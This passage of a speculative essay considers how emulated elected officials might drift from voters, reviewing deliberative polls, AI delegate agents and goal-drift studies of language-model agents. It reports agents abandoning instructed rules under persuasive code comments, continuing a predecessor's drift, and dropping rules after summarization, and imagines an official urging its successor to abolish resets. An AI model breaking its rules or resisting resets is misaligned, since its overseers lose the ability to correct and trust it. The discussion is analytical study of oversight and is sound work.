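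We also can't conclude that the members learned what the public later learned, because they may have started out close to the public. Ireland then had 13 months of argument, including a full campaign, so many voters had been through a loose version of the same process and the referendum can't serve as a control group. But the result fits the idea that when voters get more time with a question, they can end up with views close to those of the people who studied it first.

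### Whether the members still speak for everyone else

Fishkin claims that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it were well informed and had time to discuss the issue. He reasons that randomly chosen participants start with opinions that match the public's, so their opinions at the end should match the ones the public would reach if everyone went through the same process.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts most of this as a description but rejects the idea that such a group should make binding decisions. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she calls the two attractions of these groups the "mirror", because they resemble the population, and the "filter", because discussion removes uninformed opinion. She argues that nobody can use both to justify giving the groups power.

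If we trust the group because it makes better decisions, we have no reason to insist on a random sample of citizens. Experts might do better still, and so might a group that included some foreigners or left out people with a stake in the result. The same reasoning implies that ordinary voters' opinions deserve no special hearing, which makes it hard to see why they should vote at all.

We might instead trust the group because its members are like us. They were when they arrived, but they have since changed through a discussion that the rest of us haven't had. A citizen at home has to assume that he would have changed his mind too, which he can't know. In Dallas, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home fell from 79% to 40%. If hardly anyone moved the other way, about half of the original supporters still supported it at the end, and a supporter watching from home couldn't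 tell which half he would have been in.

Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) also compares the idea that assembly members are "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. The comparison would apply more strongly to an emulation, which could claim to be literally the nurse the district knows.

Fishkin replies that outsiders needn't follow the group blindly, because they can look at its reasons. In a 2011 deliberative poll on Japanese pensions, support for moving to private individual accounts fell from 69% to 29%, and he says the reason was easy to see: people didn't want to carry the investment risk themselves. He also argues that a government has to act on some majority, and that ordinary polls ask only a small sample too. We would rather have a jury's verdict from after the trial than from before it. Courts and parliaments already bind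 millions of people who took no part in their discussions.

His most ambitious reply is to let everyone take part. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a *Deliberation Day*, when the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups before an election. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, doing this face to face would be a massive undertaking, but automated moderators could make it more realistic. Lafont thinks assemblies should mainly help other citizens think through an issue, rather than advise politicians, according to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Democracy without Shortcuts*.

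I think Lafont is right that a sample whose members have changed no longer mirrors the public, and Fishkin is right that this doesn't make its conclusions worthless. In British Columbia and Ireland the disagreement did little harm because the voters made the final decision. But a representative votes on hundreds of bills that never go to a referendum.

Lafont describes two ways voters can get a representative to act on their views. They can threaten to remove anyone who ignores them, or they can choose someone who already shares their views and leave that person alone. For an emulated official who runs fast, the next election is too distant to be much of a threat, so voters must rely almost entirely on shared views. Once the official's views change, the only argument left for trusting the official is that the voters would have changed in the same way.

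### The test and what it lets through

By that argument, a change in an emulated official counts as learning rather than drift if the official's original or constituents would make the same change given the same information and time.

A deliberative poll could test whether constituents would change their minds as the emulation did. If the emulated nurse now wanted to protect the seabed, organizers could give several hundred people from the fishing district the same hearings and the same chance to argue, and give a control group neither. If the participants moved towards protecting the seabed about as far as the emulation had, and the control group didn't, the change would look like learning. The original nurse, if she were alive, could attend the hearings too.

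These two versions can give different results. Evidence about hospitals might persuade a nurse but not most fishermen. If so, the official has stayed close to its original but moved away from its district, and we can't use the test to decide whether closeness to the original or to the district matters more.

The test also passes some changes it shouldn't. Suppose the trawler companies chose every witness. A random sample that heard the same witnesses would probably change its mind in the same way, so the official's change would count as learning even though the evidence was slanted. The committee that checks the briefing papers is important because the "same information" has to be information that people on both sides would accept as fair.

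Friendship causes a similar problem. If a hundred residents worked beside the official's party colleagues for ten years, many would become loyal to them, and the district wouldn't want to call that learning. Organizers would have to give the residents the official's evidence without contact with those colleagues. They would still need to include some discussion, because information alone seems to have little effect.

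### After one, ten and a hundred years

The Dallas event gave each of its five subjects about three hours. An official's working year is closer to 2,000 hours. Nobody would need to sit through all of it, though, because different panels could each take one subject. If the official divides its time equally among 20 subjects, the work looks like this:

| Time in office (subjective) | Hours per subject | Full-time work for each panel |
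| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 100 | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 6 months |
| 100 years | 10,000 | 5 years |

Testing the official after one subjective year would be expensive but possible. Asking each participant for 100 hours is reasonable, since the members of British Columbia's assembly probably spent a few hundred hours on one subject. Twenty panels of 200 people would require 4,000 participants and a similar number of controls. The results would arrive late, because at a speed-up of 100 the official would live through almost five more subjective years during a panel's two and a half weeks of work.

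After ten years, the answers would be much less reliable. The people who could leave their jobs for six months would be unrepresentative of the district. By the end they would also be semi-professional politicians, so Lafont's objection would apply almost fully. And panels that each study one subject would miss the changes in view that come from connecting subjects, as when an official thinks differently about hospitals after years of working on the budget.

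The nurse could avoid that last problem by doing the whole ten years herself. But ageing and her own life would have changed her too. She is also only one person. In the earlier illustration, random drift typically moves a mind about 3 points in ten years. Two minds drifting separately would typically end up more than 4 points apart, even if both had learned the same things. So nobody could tell from a small difference between the nurse and her emulation which of them had drifted.

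After a hundred years, each panel would need five years of full-time work on its single subject, so at a speed-up of 100 the official's four-year term would end before the panels finished. No human could sit through the whole century, and a human altered to make that possible would be very much like an emulation. So nobody could tell us what the nurse would have concluded after a century of hearings.

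A new copy started from the saved state could hear the evidence at the official's speed, and AI agents might deliberate on behalf of particular citizens, but both would be software standing in for the humans we wanted to ask. The official could also spend a weekend explaining to a panel of residents why it changed its mind. If they rejected its reasons, it might have drifted, or it might have learned something that takes decades to understand. Their agreement would be better evidence that it had learned, but not conclusive, because an official with a century of practice at debate could probably argue persuasively for views it had drifted into.

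## AI agents that stand in for people

Some language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, already speak for particular people. An operator gives the model notes about one person and instructs it to argue or vote on that person's behalf. In the terms used earlier, these agents are simulations, not emulations. They are still useful here because the people they represent are alive and can say whether the agent got them right. Researchers have also measured how far such agents stray from their instructions over a long task.

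Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an agent that votes on each bill as its owner would. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a computer model of residents voting on a public budget, in which delegates that had learned absent voters' habits produced much the same results as full turnout. This finding only helps if real agents can learn voters' habits and keep up when those habits change.

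### How close an agent is at the start

Researchers call a model built from one person's answers a *digital twin*. They usually test a twin by hiding some of the answers and checking whether it can predict them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions each. Twins built from it correctly predicted about 72% of the hidden answers. People don't always give the same answers twice, so researchers divide the twin's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. The result is 0.88, which implies that people repeated about 82% of their answers.

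*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports a similar figure, 86%, for agents built from interviews and surveys. It also reports that the twins in the larger dataset reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. A twin that predicts answers its subject has already given might be worse at predicting the answers that person would give in three years.

Accuracy also varies between groups. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used 267 Brazilians' choices between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. Models were trained on half of the participants, then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives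 or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the 77% is probably out of date, but the gaps between groups may persist.

An emulation should do far better than this on the day of the scan, since it would have the original's memories rather than a questionnaire. But it could still predict some constituents' opinions better than others'. The emulated nurse, for example, would probably predict the opinions of other hospital workers better than those of trawler crews.

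### An agent that takes part while its user is away

In 2026 researchers opened Habermolt, a public website where agents debate on behalf of absent users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An agent interviews its user and saves whatever seems worth keeping in a plain text document called its *memory*. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks statements that other agents have proposed, and the site combines the rankings to pick a winning statement. The user may not know that this has happened. Users can also send an agent into a particular debate, after it interviews them about that topic.

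By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those that followed a topic interview averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of those agents had a substantial memory. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive.

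The comparison uses 766 opinions written from memory but only 33 from topic interviews. Users who bother to send an agent into a debate probably have stronger and more unusual views on it, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the most likely explanation, which Low and colleagues suspect, is that the language model's default view appears in place of the user's.

An earlier experiment shows the same pull more directly. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) invented 100 American voters and asked language models to cast their votes on contested policies. In one version the model predicted how each voter would vote, and in the other it judged which vote would serve the voter's long-term interests, much as Burke told his constituents he would. The researchers then checked how often the votes matched the model's default answer, the one it gave when no voter was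 described.

| Model | Match with default when predicting the vote | Match with default when judging long-term interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On questions where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, the same instruction moved votes towards the experts' view, which happened to match the models' defaults. The voters were fictional and the models are now old, but this is a clear case of directional drift. A change of instructions was enough to move all the simulated voters' agents the same way, without any time passing.

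Emulations of 400 different people wouldn't share a default, so a chamber of them shouldn't converge for this reason, though a chamber with many copies of one person might. An official that had lost touch with its district would most likely fill the gaps with its own opinions. That is less troubling when the opinions are the nurse's than when they are a language model's defaults, because the district elected her.

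### Errors and changes of mind

Habermolt lets users edit anything their agent has written. Each week it emails them the recent action that a language model rated most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The sample is small, but the true rate among similar users is probably between about 5% and 16%.

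Some of Habermolt's other users may have been satisfied with their agents. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans took part in short budget discussions and generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But they were surveyed about an agent they had just used, whereas Habermolt's users had to return to the site to check on theirs and, like most voters, had other things to do.

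When a user does correct an opinion, the site's records don't show whether the agent got it wrong or the user changed their mind. Suppose an agent writes that its user supports a new airport runway, and a month later the user changes the opinion to oppose it. The agent may have misread a remark about cheap holidays, or the user may have supported the runway until they read a report about noise. The site has the same two texts in both cases. Telling the cases apart would require knowing what the user thought when the agent wrote the opinion, but nobody asked the user then because the agent was meant to save them the trouble.

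When a user revises an opinion the agent wrote, the right fix depends on the reason. If the agent made an error, it may have made the same one in other debates, and those opinions need correcting too. If the user changed their mind, the old opinions were accurate when the agent wrote them, and only future ones should change. Low and colleagues suggest asking users, when they make the revision, whether the agent was wrong or they had changed their mind. That would help if people remember correctly what they used to think. It wouldn't fix the older opinions, because the site applies corrections only to what the agent writes next, and users have to find and edit the rest themselves.

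People can change their minds quickly. Anthis and colleagues had participants divide a budget between four AI safety priorities before and after each discussion. Participants' own divisions moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. The study had no group that simply answered twice, so some of this movement is probably ordinary inconsistency, and the interview with the agent may have prompted some rethinking. But an agent that keeps arguing for what its user said in the interview could be out of date by the end of the session. Anthis and colleagues list this among the risks of their method, since the person isn't in the discussion to reconsider.

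If an emulated official and the voters no longer agreed, an investigator could check whether the official had changed by comparing the emulation with its state saved on election day. The voters would have no saved state, so the investigator would have to rely on old polls and on what people said they remembered.

The lack of corrections probably carries over to emulations better than the similarity of opinions does, because it reflects how humans behave. But Habermolt is an experimental website with little at stake, while a member of parliament has opponents and journalists who complain without being asked.

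### Holding a goal for thirty steps

Habermolt's agents contribute briefly to many debates. To see whether an agent's aims shift during one long task, researchers give it a goal, put it under pressure to abandon the goal, and watch what it does. They call any departure *goal drift*. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulation in which an agent manages a fictional hedge fund. Its instructions tell it to maximize profit, and it receives messages urging it to care about pollution instead. At each step the researchers calculated

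drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*

where *A* is the money in stocks that serve the goal, *M* is the money in stocks that work against it, and *T* is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, this is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks. A fund with 70% in profitable stocks and 30% in green ones scores 0.3.

GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, drifted, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. This suggests that newer agents can hold a simple goal under steady pressure. That is mildly reassuring about language models, but it is weak evidence about a mind that lives for centuries. A language model's internal settings don't change while it works, so its past affects it only through the text it can still read. An emulation's experiences would change its simulated brain, and therefore how it interprets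 later experiences, so it could drift without any single message having persuaded it.

### Taking over a drifting predecessor's work

Menon and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which each newer model took over the fund from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps and managed it for another 10. The new model received the full record of those 30 steps, during which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually increased it. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting generally worked out the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably went back to maximizing profit, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the tests.

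In a variant, the instructions told the agent to cut emissions first and switch to profit once it passed a set threshold. GPT-4o mini handled the first phase and the ten steps after it. Most of the models that then took over put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green stocks they already held. A new minister might similarly stop approving a predecessor's grants but leave the existing ones running.

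Some models also kept following their own past actions after their goal changed. When the researchers replaced the profit goal with an emissions goal partway through, the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on as before, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A representative that did the same would keep building the sea wall after the voters had turned against it.

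These results have several limits. Every takeover in the main test started from the same GPT-4o mini run, and each model had only ten attempts. Some of the drift came from vague instructions. GPT-5 mini kept to the goal much better when the instructions said that the budget included stocks it already held. In a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in an emergency room, models mostly recovered from the inherited drift. The goal there was to see insured patients first, and "drift" meant putting the sickest first. Many people would prefer the agent that drifted. The score measures distance from instructions, so it can't show whether a change is for the better.

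An emulated official could also inherit a predecessor's habits. A newly elected one might read 200 subjective years of committee minutes and conclude that this is how the job is done, and a restarted one might rely on notes it wrote after it had drifted. The files wouldn't show which decisions resulted from drift. But the language models may have been unusually easy to influence, because they are trained to continue text and were given the old record as if it were their own earlier work. A human, and presumably an emulation, can tell the difference between remembering a decision and reading about someone else's.

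### Longer runs and newer models

The models that Menon and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a related weakness in somewhat newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The seven models tested never broke a standing rule while they could see it, but broke it 30% of the time after software had condensed their record into a summary, mostly because the summary had left the rule out. Newer models can evidently still lose an instruction, although this was closer to a failure of knowledge than of values.

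Agents' performance doesn't seem to decline smoothly over much longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model collapsed into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. The collapses didn't clearly coincide with the agent's working memory filling up. Emulations that behaved like this would be prone to the rare, sudden conversions discussed earlier. But nothing suggests that a healthy human mind fails the way these programs do, and people who lose track of what they're doing usually notice.

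Gradual drift can be hard for an agent to notice during a task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that goal drift builds up from actions that each look reasonable at the time. This seems just as true of parliaments, where each small compromise can be defended.

### Drifting towards values already held

Agents that write software, at least, drift more readily in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the agent to skip a security check to save time, and another required it to keep the check. The code contained comments with arguments for breaking whichever rule was in force. The researchers ran each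 combination ten times.

GPT-5 mini at first followed a rule to skip the security check, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, its behaviour barely changed. Haiku 4.5 kept to the security check rule in both directions. Both models dropped a rule that put data quality above privacy but kept the opposite rule. They gave way more easily under pressure towards security or privacy, which their training had presumably already taught them to value. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception and gave up privacy under pressure.

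GPT-5 mini had kept to its goal throughout the basic trading test, so an agent that keeps to its goal in one job may not do so in another. How well it kept to its goal seems to depend partly on whether it was asked to act against values it already had.

If emulations worked the same way, an official would drift away from its mandate and towards its original. Suppose the nurse privately cared about the seabed but promised to put harbour jobs first because the district wanted that. Each scientist who testified about the seabed would make the promise a little harder for the emulated official to keep, and it would be the first commitment the official gave up. The official would move away from its voters but not from the nurse. Voters would then do better to choose candidates by their existing beliefs than by their promises.

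One reason for caution is that the study covers three small models, three pairs of values and 12 tasks, and the comments in the code were written to persuade. Developers also train models deliberately to care about security and privacy, so these values may be more firmly fixed than most of a person's opinions. More importantly, the models' values stayed the same throughout the test and only their obedience to the rule changed, whereas an emulation's values could change too. The nurse's convictions might keep bringing the official back towards her views for the first few decades of a long term, but after 400 subjective years the official's convictions might no longer match hers.

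## Returning the official to a saved state

The nurse's convictions may not keep an emulated official close to its district for 400 subjective years, but no single copy has to serve that long. Every few subjective years, an operator could *reset* the official by ending the running emulation and starting a new copy from the state saved on election day. The new copy would begin without its predecessor's drift or experience, so it would first need a *briefing*, the subjective time it takes to learn what has happened since that state was saved.

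### Testing a state and replacing its copies

A saved state has the same loyalties every time someone starts it, so Shulman suggested in 2010 that testers examine those loyalties before giving copies any power. Testers could put copies through psychological examinations and staged situations, and watch the emulation's software as it makes decisions. If the state passed, its copies would work for a limited time, having agreed beforehand to be deleted. Fresh copies of the same state would then replace them, "preventing ideological drift".

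Voters can't examine a human candidate this thoroughly, because someone who discovers that one bribe was a test will suspect the next. But testers could offer a different bribe to each of a thousand copies of the nurse, and each copy would think hers was the first.

Shulman was thinking of armies, police forces and bureaucracies more than parliaments. He used *superorganism* to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He expected competition to favour such groups because they could copy and delete their members freely.

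Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that he suspected Shulman was picturing a mind's values as a small file that takes almost no resources to store and use throughout a large system. Hanson doubted that anyone can separate values so neatly from the rest of a large mind. If they can't, copies may change their values as they adapt to different jobs, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

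He also thinks the method would waste a lot of skill. A central emulation that allows only brief copies of itself would innovate much less. Copies that spend years on different tasks may become much better at them, but merging what they have learned into one mind may not be easy. Evolution has already adapted people to small, loyal teams, so he suspects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

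Hanson would rely on contracts and property rights for most of the same benefits. An emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life, including its end date, before the copy exists. Such an agreement would help end an official's service on time, but it would do less to control the official's votes, because nobody can write a contract covering bills that don't exist yet.

Much of this disagreement is about scale. Hanson accepts that teams and firms often share values, and objects mainly to the idea that shared values could unite a civilization. One seat in parliament is a very small organization, so his doubts about superorganisms are a weak argument against resetting one official, but his point about lost skill is a stronger one.

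### A fresh copy for the hard questions

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether an institution run by AI could keep to its founding values for millions of years. They write mostly about newly designed AI systems, which they expect to arrive before emulations, but several of their methods would work on any mind that an operator can copy and restart.

They accept that constantly resetting everyone would prevent competent work. An experienced official could instead keep the seat, and the operator could start a fresh copy of the saved state for each difficult or important question, telling it only what it needed to judge that question. Suppose that after 150 subjective years the official is about to vote to close the harbour to trawlers. A fresh copy of the nurse hears how the fish stocks are doing, what the bill would change and who would lose their jobs. She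 has never met the official's colleagues, so friendship with them can't have influenced her.

She still depends on whoever briefs her, and people can summarize a long dispute in many ways. Finnveden and colleagues would start several copies, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, let some of them advise on how to brief others, and have them discuss their conclusions. If one copy hears from trawler crews first and opposes the bill, while another hears from marine biologists first and supports it, we have learned very little about what the nurse wants.

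They treat this kind of sensitivity to irrelevant details as one sign of drift. Another sign is that a less-informed version of a mind, after hearing a short, accurate summary of what its better-informed self now wants, is confident that acting on those wants would break a rule it never wanted broken.

That second check would work well for some promises. If the nurse promised never to vote to close the hospital, a fresh copy of her could see, without understanding health finance, that the official had broken the promise. The check would work less well for the nurse's preference for jobs over the seabed, because a fresh copy can't tell from a summary whether 150 years of evidence justify reversing it. The copy would be in much the same position as the residents who hear the official explain itself over a weekend.

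When work requires one mind to study a subject for years, Finnveden and colleagues suggest using supervisors who know less about it. In their example, a researcher studies a topic, and copies who spend much less time on it have to approve each new insight or design. These supervisors couldn't judge whether every decision was the best one, but they could prevent a catastrophe.

In a parliament, the official might spend five subjective years negotiating a fisheries treaty. A copy of the nurse could spend one day a month reading the latest draft, with the power to veto it. By the end she would have spent 60 days on the treaty, which is probably too little time to become attached to the negotiators. But the veto could weaken the official's bargaining position. Other parties make concessions because they expect the official to keep its side of the deal, and they might offer less if someone outside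 the negotiations could cancel it.

What the supervisors read could change them too. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be enough for a few unaffected supervisors to raise the alarm. The operator would then reset the official and the supervisors together. They also suggest monitoring parts of the official's mind directly, so that a supervisor could notice a large change in its goals without hearing the arguments that caused it.

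### Why a majority vote misses a shared push

They also suggest giving the same decision to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and following the majority. They claim only that this removes drift that is "effectively random".

Suppose the nurse, as she was on election day, would vote against a certain bill. In one case, random drift gives each of her copies an independent 20% chance of voting for it. In another, ten years of attending the same party dinners have pushed every copy in the same direction, and each has a 60% chance of voting for it.

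| Kind of drift | One copy votes for the bill | Majority of 9 does | Majority of 25 does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 20% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Shared push | 60% | 73% | 85% |

Having more copies vote brings the result closer to what the typical copy now prefers. This corrects mistakes while the typical copy still sides with the nurse, but once it no longer does, adding copies makes the wrong result more certain.

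Engineers who protect data by storing several copies face the same problem. The chance that random damage will change most of the copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this assumes the errors are at least partly independent, and that no arrangement of data within one computer would protect it from a meteor that hit the whole machine. A party leader who charms every copy of the nurse in the same way is a similar threat.

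Comparing experienced copies with fresh ones would reveal more. If nine copies with ten years in office support the bill, and nine fresh copies with different briefings oppose it, something in those ten years probably changed the first group's minds, though it could have been learning. No comparison between copies of the nurse would reveal a prejudice she already had when the state was saved, because they would all share it.

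### How long each run should last

Regular resets limit both random and directional drift, because every new copy starts from the same saved state. At a speed-up of 100, resetting the official every five subjective years would split a four-year term into 80 runs, each lasting about 18 calendar days. If each run began with half a subjective year of briefing, briefings would take up 40 of the term's 400 subjective years.

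In return, no copy spends more than five years in office. With the invented numbers used earlier for an official's position on a 100-point scale, a copy would typically move about 2 points at random and half a point in the common direction in that time. Without resets, an official would typically move 20 points at random and 40 in the common direction over 400 years.

Shorter runs would leave less time for drift but use more of the term for briefing. To find a balance, let *r* be the length of a run and *b* the length of a briefing, both in subjective years. Briefing then takes up a share *b*/*r* of the official's time. Suppose too that the official's work loses 1% of its value to voters for each year since the saved state. The average loss over a run is half the loss at the end, or 0.005 × *r*. If we call that 0.005 *k*, the total loss is

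loss = *b*/*r* + *k* × *r*

Setting the derivative, −*b*/*r*² + *k*, to zero gives the best length, *r* = √(*b*/*k*). If *b* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.005, the best run lasts 10 years. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either one for an emulation.

| Length of run (subjective years) | Lost to briefing | Lost to drift | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 50.5% |
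| 5 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 1% | 25% | 26% |

Halving or doubling the best length adds only 2.5 percentage points to the loss, so a parliament could estimate *b* and *k* roughly and still do fairly well. The shape of the drift doesn't change the best length much either. If drift were entirely random, the loss from drift would grow with the square root of *r*, and the best length would be about 16 years, assuming the same 5% loss to drift for a ten-year run.

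Testers could estimate *k* before an election by running copies of the candidate in an imitation parliament for 20 subjective years, which would take 73 calendar days at a speed-up of 100. Finnveden and colleagues imagine testing a human mind with unlimited digital copies in a similar way, by holding thousands of conversations with it and watching how it behaved after years in different surroundings. But an imitation parliament may lack whatever causes drift in a real one. If it is wrong to end an official after 20 years, it is presumably also wrong to do this to a test copy.

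### When there is more and more to learn

A briefing would not stay at half a year, because a chamber running at the official's speed would keep adding to the record. Suppose a fresh copy needs about four days to learn each year of that record, which is 1% of the time the chamber took to produce it. If *k* stays at 0.005, the best run gets longer as the record grows:

| Record since the saved state (subjective years) | Briefing | Best length of run | Total loss |
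| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 100 | 1 year | 14 years | 14% |
| 200 | 2 years | 20 years | 20% |
| 400 | 4 years | 28 years | 28% |
| 4,000 | 40 years | 89 years | 89% |

The fourth row shows the end of a four-year term at a speed-up of 100, and the last row shows the end of one at 1,000. By the end of the faster term, resets would be almost useless, because each copy would spend 40 years being briefed and then stay in office long enough to drift a long way. If the operator kept to five-year runs at a speed-up of 100, the last copy would spend nearly four of its five years being briefed, and briefings would take up about 160 of the term's 400 years.

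For jobs that take a long time to learn, Shulman suggests training one emulation, saving its state, and making the working copies from that state. An emulated official could start each run from the most recently briefed state and would only have to catch up on the last five years. If each briefing took half a year, the saved state would accumulate 40 subjective years of briefings over the term. That is a tenth of the time an official without resets would spend in office, but the later copies would no longer start with the mind that the voters elected.

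Testers could check each briefed state for loyalty before using it, but such checks might not work indefinitely. A post on Redwood Research's blog proposes that an AI system that starts with the right goals will generally, though not always, go wrong after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for good goals with fixed, unreliable tests. Even a good test could eventually fail. If each update had a 1% chance of letting a change of loyalty through unnoticed, there would be a 55% chance of at least one such change in 80 updates.

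### What the new copy doesn't know

Frequent resets would have some of the same drawbacks as term limits, which shifted influence from state legislators to agency officials who could stay. An official reset every ten years would never have more than ten years' experience of its own, while its advisers might have 300.

Colleagues who don't reset would have an advantage too. Suppose one of them wants the nurse's vote on a fishing quota. He fails to persuade the first copy, so he tries a different argument on the second. By the thirtieth copy he would know which arguments move her and which make her angry, while she would be meeting him for the first time. Even if each attempt had only a 5% chance of working, 80 of them would give him a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A briefing could warn her about him, but it would have to cover everyone who might try this. Resetting the whole chamber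 at once would remove his advantage, but then nobody would remember why the last compromise failed.

Short runs would also keep an official from becoming mentally rigid or going mad with age. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought this could happen after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, and suggested that if so, employers might invest only in training backups saved before some critical age.

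Forgetting could also protect secrets. Shulman imagines two rival states inspecting each other's territory with joint teams of emulations. If the teams regularly return to saved states, each country can let them in with less fear that what they see will help the other side attack. A parliament could do the same with members who oversee its intelligence services.

### Notes from a drifted predecessor

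The obvious source of information for a new copy is the copy that has just served. Language models that took over a drifting agent's work often continued its drift, and an emulated official could do the same even if both copies acted in good faith. If the outgoing copy has come to trust the party leader, it will write that the party leader is trustworthy, and the nurse will believe it because she trusts her own judgment.

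The official could also act in bad faith. Shulman's scheme relies on each copy agreeing in advance to be deleted, but that willingness can drift like any other attitude. After nine years, an official may have friends and unfinished work that the saved state never had, and it could write notes to persuade the next copy to abolish resets.

One protection would be to let other people, including the official's opponents, write the briefings, and to give different copies different briefings. A much stricter protection would limit how much information can pass between copies. In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes a president who wants to justify a war without revealing secret evidence. A copy of the president explains the evidence to a copy of a sceptical citizen inside a sealed safe. Only a single bit comes out, and the citizen learns from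 it whether their copy was convinced.

This could work for the occasional yes-or-no vote, because one bit can pass on almost none of a predecessor's loyalties. But one bit can't include an explanation either, so a new copy that learned only that its predecessor had supported the harbour bill would know nothing about the harbour.

### Changes that the voters might want

Resets would remove learning along with drift. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods would also reduce change that comes from reflection, and they hope many people would want such change. An institution that feared drift enough could forbid any reasoning that might cause it, and so end progress in philosophy. In the most extreme case Finnveden and colleagues consider, the institution would also halt technological and social progress.

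Returning an official to a saved state could prevent a change of mind like Harry Blackmun's. He turned against the death penalty after what he saw as two decades of failed attempts to make it fair. If an emulation of Blackmun had returned to its 1972 state every ten years, each copy could have read that earlier attempts had failed, but none would have watched it happen for 22 years. A good summary might have persuaded them, but information alone did little to change opinions in the experiments that came before the deliberative polls.

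Voters could let the official keep a particular change by adopting a later state as the new starting point. A panel of residents that had heard the same evidence could recommend when to do this. The official could then improve, but only as far and as fast as human panels could follow its reasons.

The voters would also change while the saved state stayed the same. Within one term, a state saved on election day would be at most four years behind them. If the district kept re-electing that state for five terms, the state would end up 20 years behind, and briefings could only partly make up for that. A copy told that most of the district now works in tourism would still judge that fact by the priorities of someone elected by trawler crews.

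I think this objection is weaker than it seems, because voters could elect a later state or a different person. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might reasonably resist all sources of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic voting. Resets fit that idea well, because voters would choose the state and nothing that happened in the chamber between elections could replace it. Resets also suit people who see a mandate as a promise. An official that should follow current opinion would need the district's latest views in every briefing and would have to be disposed to act on them.

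### Who chooses the saved state

The power to choose the starting point could be large because there could be so many saved states to choose from. If emulations archived themselves every five minutes, as Hanson thinks they could afford to, a candidate would leave about 105,000 saved states in a single subjective year of campaigning. All of them would be the nurse, but some would come from the hour after a furious argument with a trawler owner and others from a relaxed evening with a party donor. Someone with access to the archive could test thousands of states and pick the one most likely to vote for a particular bill.

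The same power would exist after the election. A government could reset an official that had just found evidence of corruption and call it routine maintenance. To prevent this, the law could fix the saved state and the dates of resets before the term began, and several parties could hold copies of the file. Shulman's inspection teams would include emulations from each side, and every member could raise the alarm independently. A similar group could watch an official's briefings and resets.

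For the same reason, it matters who sets the loyalty tests that a saved state has to pass. Shulman thought that a government could use copies of one trusted state to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". There might be enough copies to assign one to every resident. Resets would prevent drift equally well in both cases, so the officials would be only as good as the saved state they started from.

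### Death or forgetting

If an emulated official ran at 100 times human speed and was returned to a saved state after every ten subjective years, a four-year term would end 40 copies. Whether that is a moral disaster or a kind of memory loss depends on what happens to a person when a copy ends.

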